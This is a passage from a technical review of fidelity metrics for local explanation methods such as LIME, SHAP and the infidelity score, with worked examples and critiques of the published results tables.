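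A single neighbour also gives a noisy measurement. For example, the least-squares line for x² at x₀ = 1 predicts 1.73 for a neighbour at 1.2, where the true output is 1.44, an error of 0.29. If the nearest neighbour is at 1.5 instead, the error is only 0.08, because the line crosses the curve near 1.58, so the more distant neighbour makes the explanation look better. Averaging over many test inputs reduces this noise, which is another reason the score suits large data sets better than small ones.

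### Root-mean-square error in a ball

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* has the most thorough sampling of the studies here, with 50,000 new points for each explained input. Its score is the usual one:

RMSE = √[ (1/m) Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² ], with m = 50,000

The evaluator samples points in a ball around x₀ by picking a random direction and then drawing a distance from the distribution that a Gaussian kernel of width σ implies. The ball's radius is set so that it would contain 99.9 per cent of an untruncated Gaussian's samples, though the paper's description of the method gives 99 per cent. With 13 features, the 99.9 per cent radius is about 5.9σ.

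The sampling scheme comes from LEMON, a 2023 variant of LIME that fits its linear surrogate to points drawn this way. LIME draws points more widely and reweights them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* introduces HF-LIME, which uses LEMON's samples but replaces the linear surrogate with a sum of hinge functions. A hinge function is zero on one side of a threshold and linear on the other, so the surrogate can bend. The study covers five tabular datasets, three kinds of black box and six kernel widths, or 90 combinations. On average, LEMON's RMSE was 47 per cent lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65 per cent lower. The paper claims that HF-LIME had the lowest error in every case, but its results show two where LEMON's was lower, both with a neural network as the black box.

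Part of the gap between LIME and the other two methods arises because the evaluator draws the test points from the same distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, while LIME fits its surrogates to points from a different one. This doesn't affect the comparison between LEMON and HF-LIME.

The results for a naive Bayes classifier on a dataset of liver patients are harder to interpret. Naive Bayes is a simple probabilistic model that treats the features as independent. The dataset has 11 features, so LIME's default width is about 2.5.

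| Kernel width σ | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.449 | 0.295 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.239 | 0.175 |
| 1.0 | 0.088 | 0.079 | 0.075 |
| 2.5 (default) | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 4.0 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The straight line's error is lowest over the largest region and highest over a fairly small one. The low error is probably because almost every point in so large a ball is far from any real patient, where naive Bayes tends to return a probability very close to 0 or 1. If it returns nearly the same value everywhere, f has almost no variance, and the bound from the workshop paper guarantees a tiny error. The same thing happens with naive Bayes on the breast cancer data, where LEMON's error falls from 0.263 at σ = 1 to 0.001 at the default width. A constant would probably do about as well, so an RMSE of 0.001 is weak evidence that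 the explanation is good.

A constant surrogate is also a useful baseline for judging large errors. Because the outputs here are probabilities, a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an RMSE above 0.5. For naive Bayes on the wine data, LIME's average error is 0.652 at the default width and 0.848 at σ = 4. Its worst average in the study is 0.985, for a neural network on the breast cancer data. In a wide enough ball, a linear surrogate's predictions can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1.

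### Matching labels: the study by Laugel and colleagues

For a classifier, the evaluator can also measure how often f and g put a point in the same class. Suppose a point in the worked example is labelled positive if the output is at least 0.25. Then f(x) = x² gives a positive label from x = 0.5 upwards, and the least-squares line g(x) = 2x − 2/3 gives one from x = 0.458 upwards. The labels differ only between those two values, so f and g agree on 97.9 per cent of [0, 2].

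Label disagreements and large numerical errors can occur in quite different parts of the neighbourhood. In the strip where the labels differ, the outputs of f and g are no more than 0.08 apart. The largest gaps are at the two ends of the interval, where f(0) = 0 and g(0) = −0.67, and f(2) = 4 and g(2) = 3.33. These gaps are about eight times as large, but the labels agree at both ends.

Laugel and colleagues, who draw the evaluation points from a ball around x₀ after fitting g, write their score as

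LocalFid(x₀, g) = Acc over z in V of ( f(z), g(z) )

where V is the ball and Acc is "a measure of accuracy, such as the AUC score". The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that g gives a higher output to a random point that f calls positive than to a random point that f calls negative. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Unlike the simple rate of agreement, it doesn't depend on the threshold applied to g. They express the radius of the ball as a fraction of the largest distance between x₀ and any point in the data, so that it can carry over from one data set to another.

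Their first experiment used the half-moons data, 1,000 points in two dimensions that form two interlocking crescents. The black box was a random forest with a test AUC of 0.93. They explained three predictions with LIME at its default settings and, for each, drew the line where the surrogate's output is 0.5, which is LIME's version of the boundary between the classes. The three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input. One of the lines sloped up when it should have sloped down.

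LocalFid for the three inputs was significantly worse at small radii than at large ones, the reverse of what one expects from a local method. Laugel and colleagues conclude that LIME had approximated the forest's overall boundary. A map of the scores over the whole data set, with a radius of 0.3, supports this, because LIME did badly where the local boundary differed from the overall one.

They then compared three methods on the half-moons and four public tables, using random forests of 200 trees as the black boxes for the tables. LIME-K is LIME with a smaller kernel width, which they tuned for each data set. LS, their own method, draws its fitting samples around the nearest point that f puts in the other class. The figures are averages over the test inputs, with standard deviations in brackets.

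| Data | LIME | LIME-K | LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.03) |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.02) |
| Credit card default | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.12) |
| Online news | 0.64 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.79 (0.07) |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.13) | 0.98 (0.02) |

Tuning the width closed most of the gap on the half-moons but very little of it on the real data, and the tuned version did slightly worse than the default on the tennis data. The credit results are the most worrying for LIME users, because an average of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.21 means that for many customers the surrogate ranked nearby points about as well as random guessing. Laugel and colleagues report that LS gains between 0.08 and 0.18 over both versions of LIME. Their table supports this for the default version, but the gain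 over the tuned version on the half-moons is only 0.01.

The text gives a radius of 0.2 for the half-moons data set, but the table's caption gives 0.05 for all five data sets. The text also gives 0.05 for the four public data sets, so only the half-moons figures are in doubt. The difference matters because LIME's score on half-moons rose with the radius in the first experiment.

The meaning of a radius also changes with the number of features. If the evaluator draws points uniformly from a ball around x₀ in two dimensions, half of them lie within 71 per cent of the radius. In 20 dimensions, half lie in the outermost 3.4 per cent of the radius. The score then mainly measures how g behaves near the edge of the ball, and very little of how it behaves closer to x₀.

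### The constant surrogate again

Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius can be too small for the ball to reach the decision boundary. If f puts every point of the ball in one class, the AUC is undefined, and any surrogate that predicts that class throughout the ball agrees with f on 100 per cent of the points. When the evaluator averages over many inputs, leaving out such balls restricts the average to inputs near a boundary, and counting them as perfect raises it.

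On the interval [0.9, 1.1], every output of x² is above 0.25, so f agrees at every point with both the least-squares line and a constant surrogate that always predicts "positive".

| Surrogate | Agreement on [0, 2] | AUC on [0, 2] | Agreement on [0.9, 1.1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares line: 2x − 2/3 | 97.9% | 1 | 100% |
| Constant: 1 | 75% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Reversed line: 3 − 2x | 43.8% | 0 | 100% |

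On the wider interval, the three surrogates are easy to tell apart, but the constant still agrees with f on three quarters of the points, which makes the line's 97.9 per cent less impressive. The line removes 22.9 of the constant's 25 percentage points of disagreement, or 92 per cent. R² is calculated the same way, with squared errors in place of wrong labels. On the narrow interval the constant makes no mistakes, so the share of disagreement removed is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

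*LEAFAGE* (2018) introduces a method that explains predictions with both examples and feature weights. It compares the average local fidelity of LIME and LEAFAGE with that of this kind of baseline, a model that always predicts the majority class. Without the baseline, a reader couldn't tell whether a high average reflected good surrogates or neighbourhoods made up mostly of one class. Both methods beat the baseline in every setting, and they did better when the black box was linear than when it was a decision tree, a random forest or a nearest-neighbour classifier. LIME was significantly ahead in 11 of the 18 settings with linear black boxes, and LEAFAGE was ahead in 5 of the 18 with non-linear ones.

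### F1 in LEAF and its replacement in REVEL

Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, built LEAF, a Python framework for scoring local linear explanations. One of its scores, local concordance, is a bounded form of point fidelity:

concordance = max(0, 1 − |f(x₀) − g(x₀)|)

LEAF computes concordance after cutting the explanation down to the K features shown to the user. This matters most for SHAP, whose baseline and contributions add up to f(x₀) only if all the contributions are kept. Suppose the baseline is 0.30 and three features contribute 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is "yes". An explanation that keeps only the largest contribution adds up to 0.45, which gives the wrong label, "no", but its concordance is still 0.85.

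For local fidelity, LEAF uses the F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of points that both models call positive, FP the number that only g calls positive, and FN the number that only f calls positive. In the worked example on [0, 2], F1 is 0.99 for the least-squares line and 0.86 for the constant. Points that both models call negative don't enter the formula, so F1 depends on which class the evaluator names "positive". If f calls 95 of 100 neighbours positive, a constant surrogate that calls them all positive has an F1 of 0.97. If the evaluator swaps the class names, the same surrogate has an F1 of 0.

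Amparore and colleagues draw the points by adding normal noise to x₀, matching the noise for each feature to that feature's spread in the training data. They acknowledge that the score depends heavily on this choice, that no canonical way of sampling exists, and that the score may favour LIME, because LIME minimises its loss on a neighbourhood of the same kind.

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-box Models*, raise two objections to F1. First, f is usually continuous, so most points near x₀ belong to the same class as x₀ and the neighbourhood is unbalanced. Second, F1 counts a near-tie at the threshold, such as 0.51 against 0.49, as a full error. The second objection applies to every score based on labels. The first is weaker for LEAF's neighbourhood than for a small ball, because noise as wide as the training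 data often moves points across a class boundary.

Their replacement compares whole vectors of class probabilities:

Local fidelity = (1/|N|) Σ [ 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C ]

The sum is over the points z in the neighbourhood N, |·| is any norm (a measure of a vector's length), and C is the distance between two probability vectors that assign probability 1 to different classes. The surrogate is linear in the logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, so its outputs are valid probabilities and the score runs from 0 to 1. With two classes, every common norm gives the same score, which is one minus the mean absolute error of the predicted probability.

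This removes the threshold, so the near-tie lowers the score by only 0.02. Class imbalance still distorts the new score, although Sevillano-García and colleagues claim otherwise. Suppose f gives a probability of 0.97 for 95 of 100 neighbours and 0.10 for the other five. A surrogate that always returns 0.97 misses all five changes of class, yet its rate of agreement is 0.95, its F1 is 0.97, and its score under the new formula is 0.957. The five points that matter most to a user carry only a twentieth of the weight in the average, whatever the penalty for each. Averaging within each class first and then across the two classes would lower the surrogate's score to 0.565.

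The new formula improves on F1 when no neighbour changes class. Every surrogate that stays on the correct side of the threshold then has the same F1, while the new score still separates them by how closely they follow the probabilities. The differences will be small, though, because a surrogate that always predicts f(x₀) already scores one minus the average distance between f(z) and f(x₀).

With more than two classes, the choice of norm also matters. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes is certain of its answer, and its surrogate gives each class a probability of 0.01. The surrogate scores 0.01 if the norm adds up the absolute differences, and 0.30 if it is the Euclidean length. Scores from studies that use the same formula with different norms are therefore not comparable.

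The experiments in the REVEL paper show how much the neighbourhood affects the score. Sevillano-García and colleagues applied LIME to neural networks that classify small images, cutting each image into square patches and greying some of them out. Local fidelity rose with the number of patches. They attribute the gain to their choice of neighbourhood, since greying out a smaller patch leaves the neighbour closer to the original image. They use their other metrics to decide how finely to cut the images.

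## Infidelity: predicted and actual change under perturbation

People read a coefficient as a prediction about change. If a feature has a coefficient of 2, raising it by one unit should raise the output of f by about two. Neighbourhood error tests this only indirectly, because the surrogate's height counts as well as its slopes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a score that compares changes in the output. They call it infidelity:

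INFD(φ) = E over I of [ (Iᵀφ − (f(x₀) − f(x₀ − I)))² ]

- φ is the vector of coefficients, one for each feature.
- I is the perturbation, a random vector that the evaluator subtracts from the explained input x₀. Its distribution determines where the score looks at f.
- Iᵀφ is the predicted drop in the output: the amount taken off each feature times that feature's coefficient, added up over the features.
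- f(x₀) − f(x₀ − I) is the actual drop, which costs one new query to f for each perturbation.
- E averages the squared gap between the two drops, so 0 is best.

Suppose two features have coefficients 3 and −1, and a perturbation lowers the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 2. The predicted drop in output is 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = −0.5, which means a rise of 0.5. If the output of f actually rises by 0.8, the gap is 0.3, and this perturbation contributes a squared gap of 0.09 to the average.

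Yeh and colleagues started from a 2018 measure by Ancona and colleagues, who set subsets of the features to 0 and correlated the summed importance of each subset with the change in output. Infidelity replaces the correlation with a mean squared error, which is easier to minimise, and allows any random perturbation.

### A line through the explained input

Take a linear surrogate that has the coefficients φ and passes exactly through the prediction it explains:

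g(z) = f(x₀) + φᵀ(z − x₀)

A linear surrogate with coefficients φ that passes through (x₀, f(x₀)) returns f(x₀) − Iᵀφ at the perturbed input z = x₀ − I. Infidelity is the expected squared difference between this value and f(z), so it measures the surrogate's error in the neighbourhood of x₀. If a method such as LIME returns a surrogate with its own intercept, infidelity depends only on the coefficients.

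In the worked example, f(x) = x² and x₀ = 1, so the actual drop is 1 − (1 − I)² = 2I − I². For a coefficient φ,

INFD = E[ ((φ − 2)I + I²)² ]

When I is uniform on [−r, r], this equals (φ − 2)²r²/3 + r⁴/5. The best coefficient is 2, and its infidelity is r⁴/5, or 0.2 at r = 1. The tangent and the least-squares line both have a slope of 2, so they get the same score despite their different heights. At r = 0.1, a slope of 2 scores 0.00002, a slope of 0 scores 0.013, and a slope of −2 scores 0.053. The least-squares line had the highest neighbourhood error of these three on the same interval because of its height.

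The remaining r⁴/5 comes from the curvature of f, and no coefficient can remove it. Yeh and colleagues show that, in general, the infidelity of the gradient (the vector of slopes of f at x₀) is at most L²/2 times the average of ‖I‖⁴, where L is the largest second derivative of f in the region. For x², L is 2 and the bound is 2r⁴/5, twice the true value. Because of the fourth power, doubling the size of the perturbations can multiply the infidelity of the gradient by 16.

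### The optimal explanation

Since infidelity is a squared error that is linear in φ before squaring, ordinary least squares finds its minimum. Write Δ(I) for the actual drop f(x₀) − f(x₀ − I). Setting the derivative of INFD with respect to φ to zero gives

E[IIᵀ] φ = E[I Δ(I)]

and, if the matrix E[IIᵀ] has an inverse,

φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I Δ(I)]

This is a regression of output changes on input changes, with no intercept. Proposition 2.1 of Yeh and colleagues states the same result in terms of integrated gradients, an explanation method that averages the gradient of f along the straight line from one input to another. Multiplying that average by I gives exactly Δ(I), so they can write

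φ* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[IIᵀ IG(I)]

where IG(I) is the average gradient between x₀ − I and x₀. The optimal explanation is then a weighted average of integrated gradients, with the matrix IIᵀ as the weight. Yeh and colleagues compare it to SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Computing φ* doesn't require any gradients, though. The regression form needs only outputs of f, so it works for a black box.

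For x² at x₀ = 1, the average gradient between 1 − I and 1 is 2 − I, and the best coefficient is the average of 2 − I weighted by I². The weights matter when the perturbations all have the same sign. If I is uniform on [0, 1], the plain average of 2 − I is 1.5, but large perturbations have more weight and pull the best coefficient down to 1.25. If the perturbation always replaces x₀ with a baseline of 0, then I is always 1, and the actual drop and the best coefficient are both 1.

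| Perturbation I | Inputs at which f is queried | Best coefficient | Its infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−r, r] | 1 − r to 1 + r | 2 | r⁴/5 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0 to 1 | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
| Always 1 | 0 only | 1 | 0 |

All three coefficients are correct answers to different questions about the same prediction. The last has the lowest infidelity only because a single coefficient can always reproduce a single number.

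The no-intercept rule also changes which coefficients are best for methods that switch features off. An ordinary least-squares line fitted to x² on [0, 1] has a slope of 1 and an infidelity of 0.033 on the same points, nearly three times that of the best coefficient, because the line doesn't pass through (x₀, f(x₀)). For x², the two coefficients agree when perturbations are symmetric around x₀, but LIME's on/off samples of a text or image can only remove parts of the input. LIME's coefficients therefore generally don't minimize infidelity, even if the evaluator uses LIME's own sampling distribution.

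Estimating φ* takes many queries when there are many features, because the sample estimate of E[IIᵀ] can be inverted only if the sample contains at least as many distinct perturbations as there are features. Yeh and colleagues drew 20,000 perturbations per image to estimate the optimum. For large photographs, they grouped pixels into 2 × 2 blocks to save memory. Where the matrix had no inverse, they used a pseudo-inverse or added a small multiple of the identity matrix, which amounts to a ridge penalty.

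### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

Yeh and colleagues show that several existing explanation methods minimise infidelity for some choice of perturbation. The function f(a, b) = ab, with explained input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), shows how the choices differ.

If the perturbation changes one randomly chosen feature by a small amount ε, the best coefficient for that feature is the change in output divided by ε. As ε shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient, which is (1, 1) here.

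If the perturbation sets one randomly chosen feature to 0, the best explanation gives each feature the drop in output caused by removing it alone, a method known as occlusion. Removing either a or b takes ab from 1 to 0, so each feature again gets 1, and the contributions add up to 2 although the output was only 1.

The Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP estimates, is a feature's average effect over every order in which the features could be added. It minimises infidelity when the perturbation removes a random subset of the d features, with probability proportional to

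(d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where k is the number of features removed and C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula divides by zero when k = 0 or k = d, so it isn't an ordinary probability distribution. Removing nothing causes no error. The infinite weight on removing everything acts as a constraint, which forces the contributions to add up exactly to f(x₀) minus the output at the baseline. For ab, each feature gets 0.5.

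If the perturbation is always the full step from x₀ to the baseline, E[IIᵀ] has no inverse and the optimum isn't unique. Any contributions that add up to the total drop are optimal, a property called completeness. For ab, (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (100, −99) all have an infidelity of 0. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, and so do DeepLIFT and LRP, two methods that pass the output of a network back through its layers. With a single baseline, all of these methods therefore have an infidelity of 0, as does any absurd explanation with the right total, so the metric can't be used to choose between them.

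The choice of perturbation can also reverse a ranking. When the evaluator removes one feature at a time, the occlusion explanation (1, 1) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley explanation (0.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0.25. When the evaluator removes both features together, occlusion predicts a drop of 2 but the actual drop is 1, so its infidelity is 1, while the Shapley explanation's is 0. A reported difference in infidelity between SHAP and occlusion may therefore reflect little more than the evaluator's choice of perturbation.

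Yeh and colleagues add two new perturbations. Square removal blacks out a square patch of an image, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. The noisy baseline moves x₀ to the baseline plus random noise. The noise makes E[IIᵀ] invertible, so there is only one best explanation.

The noisy baseline isn't very local. The evaluator queries f only at x₀ and at points scattered around the baseline, which for a digit image are all-black pictures with noise added. If f is smooth and the noise is small, then among the explanations that satisfy completeness, least squares picks the one closest to the gradient of f at the baseline. A pixel that is black in x₀ then gets f's slope at the black picture, which can be quite different from f's slope at x₀. Yeh and colleagues point out that their noisy-baseline map for a handwritten 6 marks an area above the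 digit where brightening the image would raise the score. By this reasoning, the map shows the effect of brightening that area on a nearly black picture, which could differ from the effect on the 6 itself.

An evaluator must also check whether an explanation consists of slopes or contributions. A contribution is a slope already multiplied by the difference between the feature and its baseline. Yeh and colleagues call slopes "local" and contributions "global", although both explain a single prediction, and score them separately. Mixing them up can produce large errors. For x² at x₀ = 3 with a baseline of 0, the slope that exactly predicts the drop to the baseline is 3, and the contribution is 9. Using 9 as the slope in the formula gives a predicted drop of 27 against an actual drop of 9, so the infidelity is 324 instead of 0.

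### The experiments of Yeh and colleagues

Yeh and colleagues tested explanations of image classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes). They scored each explanation on 1,000 random perturbations and averaged the scores over 50 images per data set. They used the noisy baseline to score slopes, which they tested only on MNIST, and square removal to score contributions.

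| Explanation | MNIST, noisy baseline | MNIST, squares | CIFAR-10, squares | ImageNet, squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 1.84 | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | – | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimum for the perturbation | 0.51 | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

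Guided back-propagation, a variant of the gradient, scored almost the same as the gradient on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and better on ImageNet (0.15). SHAP has no ImageNet score because its regression returned only noise with so many pixels.

The optimum necessarily has the lowest infidelity in every column because Yeh and colleagues computed it by minimising that score, as they acknowledge. The bottom row is more useful as a measure of the infidelity that no set of coefficients can avoid. On CIFAR-10 with square removal, that minimum is about 2.27, so SHAP's 5.78 is about 3.5 above it and the gradient's 15.99 is nearly 14 above it. Without the minimum, a reader can't tell from a raw infidelity score whether the coefficients are poor or f is too curved for any linear explanation.

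Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations depend on the model by replacing the last layer of a trained network with random weights and comparing the explanations before and after. When the signs of the importance scores were ignored, the rank correlation was 0.28 for the square-removal optimum and between 0.57 and 0.62 for the other methods. With the signs kept, every method had a low correlation, from 0.10 to 0.18, so the optimum has an advantage only when the signs are ignored.

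Yeh and colleagues also ran a study with people. Each input had an image of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption, each with an accuracy above 0.95. They then showed participants an input, the prediction and an explanation, and asked which half the model was using. The infidelity perturbation removed the left or right half of the input.

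| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimum | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgement. Their results are consistent with this, but the study had only 16 participants, who each did eight tasks, so each explanation received 32 answers. The first three accuracies correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, where guessing would give 16 on average. The evidence is therefore a single contrast, between the optimum and the other explanations. The optimum had a large advantage in this test because its perturbation already divided the picture into the two halves the participants had to choose between, so the explanation in effect showed them how much the output fell when each half disappeared.

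### Sensitivity and smoothing

Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a second score, max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation can change when the input moves slightly:

SENS(φ, x₀, r) = max over ‖y − x₀‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(y) − φ(x₀)‖

Here φ(y) is the explanation that the same method gives for the nearby input y. For the gradient of x² with r = 0.1, the largest change is 0.2. Like stability, low sensitivity doesn't guarantee fidelity. However, Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation changes much faster than f around x₀, its infidelity must be large at some nearby input.

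They then ask whether averaging can lower both scores. The smoothed explanation of x₀ is a weighted average of the explanations of nearby inputs, and SmoothGrad is the special case that averages gradients with a Gaussian kernel. One of their artificial examples, a function of two features, a and b, shows why this might work. Its gradient flips between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in narrow stripes, while over longer distances the output rises by about half a unit for each unit of either feature. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which predicts no change if b is raised to 15.9. The output actually rises to 18, so the squared gap between the predicted and actual change is 4. Averaging the gradient over a wide region gives (0.5, 0.5), which predicts a change of 2 and has a gap of 0.

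Smoothing does not change the gradient of x² at x₀. The gradient at z is 2z, and its average over points placed symmetrically around x₀ is 2x₀, the same as the gradient at x₀. Smoothing helps only when the gradient has fluctuations that averaging cancels out.

A theorem in the paper makes this precise. Writing φ̄ for the smoothed explanation,

INFD(φ̄, x₀) ≤ [ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) ] × average of INFD(φ, z) over the neighbours z

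C₁ is small when f's response to perturbations differs little between x₀ and its neighbours, relative to the error the neighbours' explanations make in predicting the response at x₀. C₂ is at most 1, and is small when the errors of the neighbours' explanations have opposite signs and cancel.

The theorem states the condition C₁ ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.71, but this can't be right because the factor 1 − 2√C₁ is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5 the factor is −0.41, which would put a negative upper limit on an average of squares. Smoothing is sure to help only if C₂ is also no larger than 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ must be at most 0.6. Even then, smoothing is compared with the average infidelity around x₀, which Yeh and colleagues say is usually very close to the infidelity at x₀.

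Yeh and colleagues report no measured values of C₁ or C₂, so their experiments are more informative than the theorem. On MNIST with the noisy baseline, smoothing cut the gradient's sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Smoothing left two scores unchanged, although Yeh and colleagues write that it improved sensitivity and infidelity for every method on every data set. The gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 stayed at 1.15, and guided back-propagation's infidelity on ImageNet stayed at 0.15. No score got worse, but several of the gains are small. On ImageNet, no method's infidelity improved by more than 0.01.

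When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose. A very wide average describes f over a large region and loses what is specific to x₀. Their claim therefore applies to moderate smoothing, and they used a radius of 0.2 in the main experiments. Low sensitivity and low infidelity don't always go together. On ImageNet, the square-removal optimum had the lowest infidelity of all the methods (0.04) but the highest sensitivity (1.33).

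### The units of the score

Like any mean squared error, infidelity has the units of the squared output. If f and the explanation's coefficients are ten times as large, the infidelity is 100 times as large, but the explanation is no worse. Infidelity can still rank explanations of the same prediction, because a change of units affects all of them equally. It can't show that one model is easier to explain than another unless their outputs have the same scale. Switching a classifier's output from probabilities to logits, the unbounded scores it computes them from, changes every infidelity value.

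The same problem arises when infidelity is averaged over inputs, even for a single model. If the typical gap between predicted and actual change is 0.1 at one input and 5 at another, the infidelities are about 0.01 and 25, and their average of about 12.5 comes almost entirely from the second input.

In the image experiments, the gradient has an infidelity of 15.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, but this doesn't show that it explains the ImageNet model 64 times better. An explanation with all its coefficients at 0 predicts no change, so its infidelity is E[Δ(I)²]. If the model's output is a probability, it can't change by more than 1, so this infidelity can't exceed 1.

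Before scoring, Yeh and colleagues apply what they call optimal scaling. They multiply each explanation by the single number c that makes its infidelity smallest. With p = Iᵀφ for the predicted drop,

c = E[p Δ] / E[p²]

and the infidelity after rescaling is

E[Δ²] × (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = E[p Δ]² / (E[p²] E[Δ²])

An explanation rescaled in this way can't score worse than all zeros, because c = 0 is always available. A score of 15.99 on CIFAR-10 is therefore possible only if E[Δ²] is at least that large, so the outputs can't be probabilities and were presumably logits. This limit also makes the near-identical CIFAR-10 scores of the gradient (15.99), integrated gradients (16.03) and guided back-propagation (15.99) look suspicious. The three methods would score about the same if none of them predicted much of the change in output, but the paper doesn't give the score of an all-zero explanation,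 which would show whether that happened.

Rescaling makes the comparison fairer to methods whose importance scores have arbitrary units, but it loses part of what infidelity is supposed to measure. An explanation that exaggerates every effect tenfold gets the same score as a correct one. If c can be negative, an explanation with every sign reversed does too. In the x² example, every nonzero coefficient rescales to the best one, so they all tie, including the reversed line's −2. Rescaling doesn't remove the factor E[Δ²], so the score still has the units of the squared output.

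Software can compute infidelity with or without rescaling, and the two kinds of score aren't comparable. Anyone using a library such as Captum, a set of explanation tools for the PyTorch framework, should check which version the chosen settings produce and report it.

Dividing infidelity by E[Δ²] removes the units. The ratio is 0 for perfect predictions of change and 1 for an all-zero explanation. For x² at x₀ = 1, the best coefficient has a ratio of 0.2/1.53 = 0.13 when the perturbations are uniform on [−1, 1], and 0.0015 when they are uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The ratio has the same weakness as R² at flat points such as x₀ = 0, where even the best coefficient has a ratio of 1.

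The units also complicate a result on robust networks. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with one trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. Infidelity was about five to nine times lower on the robust network for all eight explanations they tested. It fell from 2.42 to 0.36 for the gradient and from 0.46 to 0.06 for the square-removal optimum. They attribute this to the smoother gradients that adversarial training produces, and their bound for the gradient supports this. But if the network's outputs changed only 40 per cent as much, infidelity would also fall by a factor of about six, even with explanations that were no better. Dividing each network's infidelity by its E[Δ²] would separate the two effects.

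### One name for several perturbation laws

The definition leaves the distribution of I open, so "infidelity" can refer to different quantities in different papers. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. In a digit image, this darkens each non-black pixel by a different amount and leaves black pixels unchanged. Yeh and colleagues either black out one square or replace the whole image with a noisy black one. A method can do well under one of these perturbations and poorly under another, as the two-feature example showed.

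The scores are also on very different scales. For integrated gradients on MNIST, Chen and colleagues report 1.7 × 10³, while Yeh and colleagues report 1.88 with square removal. The networks and perturbations differ, and Chen and colleagues' formula has no rescaling step. Their method, FANS, has the lowest infidelity on all three of their image data sets: 9.0 × 10² on MNIST, 1.2 × 10⁴ on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.7 × 10⁴ on CIFAR-10. LIME has the highest on CIFAR-10, at 1.1 × 10⁹.

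An infidelity of 900 means that the predicted and actual changes typically differ by 30 units of output. If the network's output was a probability, an all-zero explanation would have scored below 1, better than every method in the comparison. With logits, it would still have scored best on MNIST unless the output typically moved by more than 30. The large values probably come from importance scores that aren't in the units of the output. FANS, for example, produces a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. If a mask gives a value of 1 to each of 100 white pixels, and the perturbation removes half their brightness on average, the predicted drop is about 50, regardless of f. A method can then lower its infidelity just by returning smaller values. Chen and colleagues calculate that FANS beats the next-best method on MNIST by 47 per cent, but without rescaling this could reflect the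 size of the values as much as their pattern.

Some of the gap for LIME may have a similar cause. If an evaluator assigns a super-pixel's full coefficient to each of its pixels, the predicted drop counts that coefficient once per pixel. For a patch of 100 pixels, the prediction would be up to 100 times too large and the squared gap up to 10,000 times too large. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they converted LIME's coefficients, so this is only a possible explanation.

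*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses a third perturbation, which removes one feature chosen uniformly at random. In its four-feature example, the output falls by 12, 3, 2 and 1 when each feature is removed alone. The explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) therefore has an infidelity of 0, compared with 25.5 for (2, 4, 3, 1) and 28 for (2, 1, 4, 3). The contributions in the first explanation are occlusion scores, which don't measure the effect of removing several features together. Removing all four lowers the output by 20, but these contributions add up to 18, so the explanation would have an infidelity of 4 under a perturbation that always removes everything. The paper also shows that tests which delete the top-ranked features, or keep only those features, can rank the same explanations differently.

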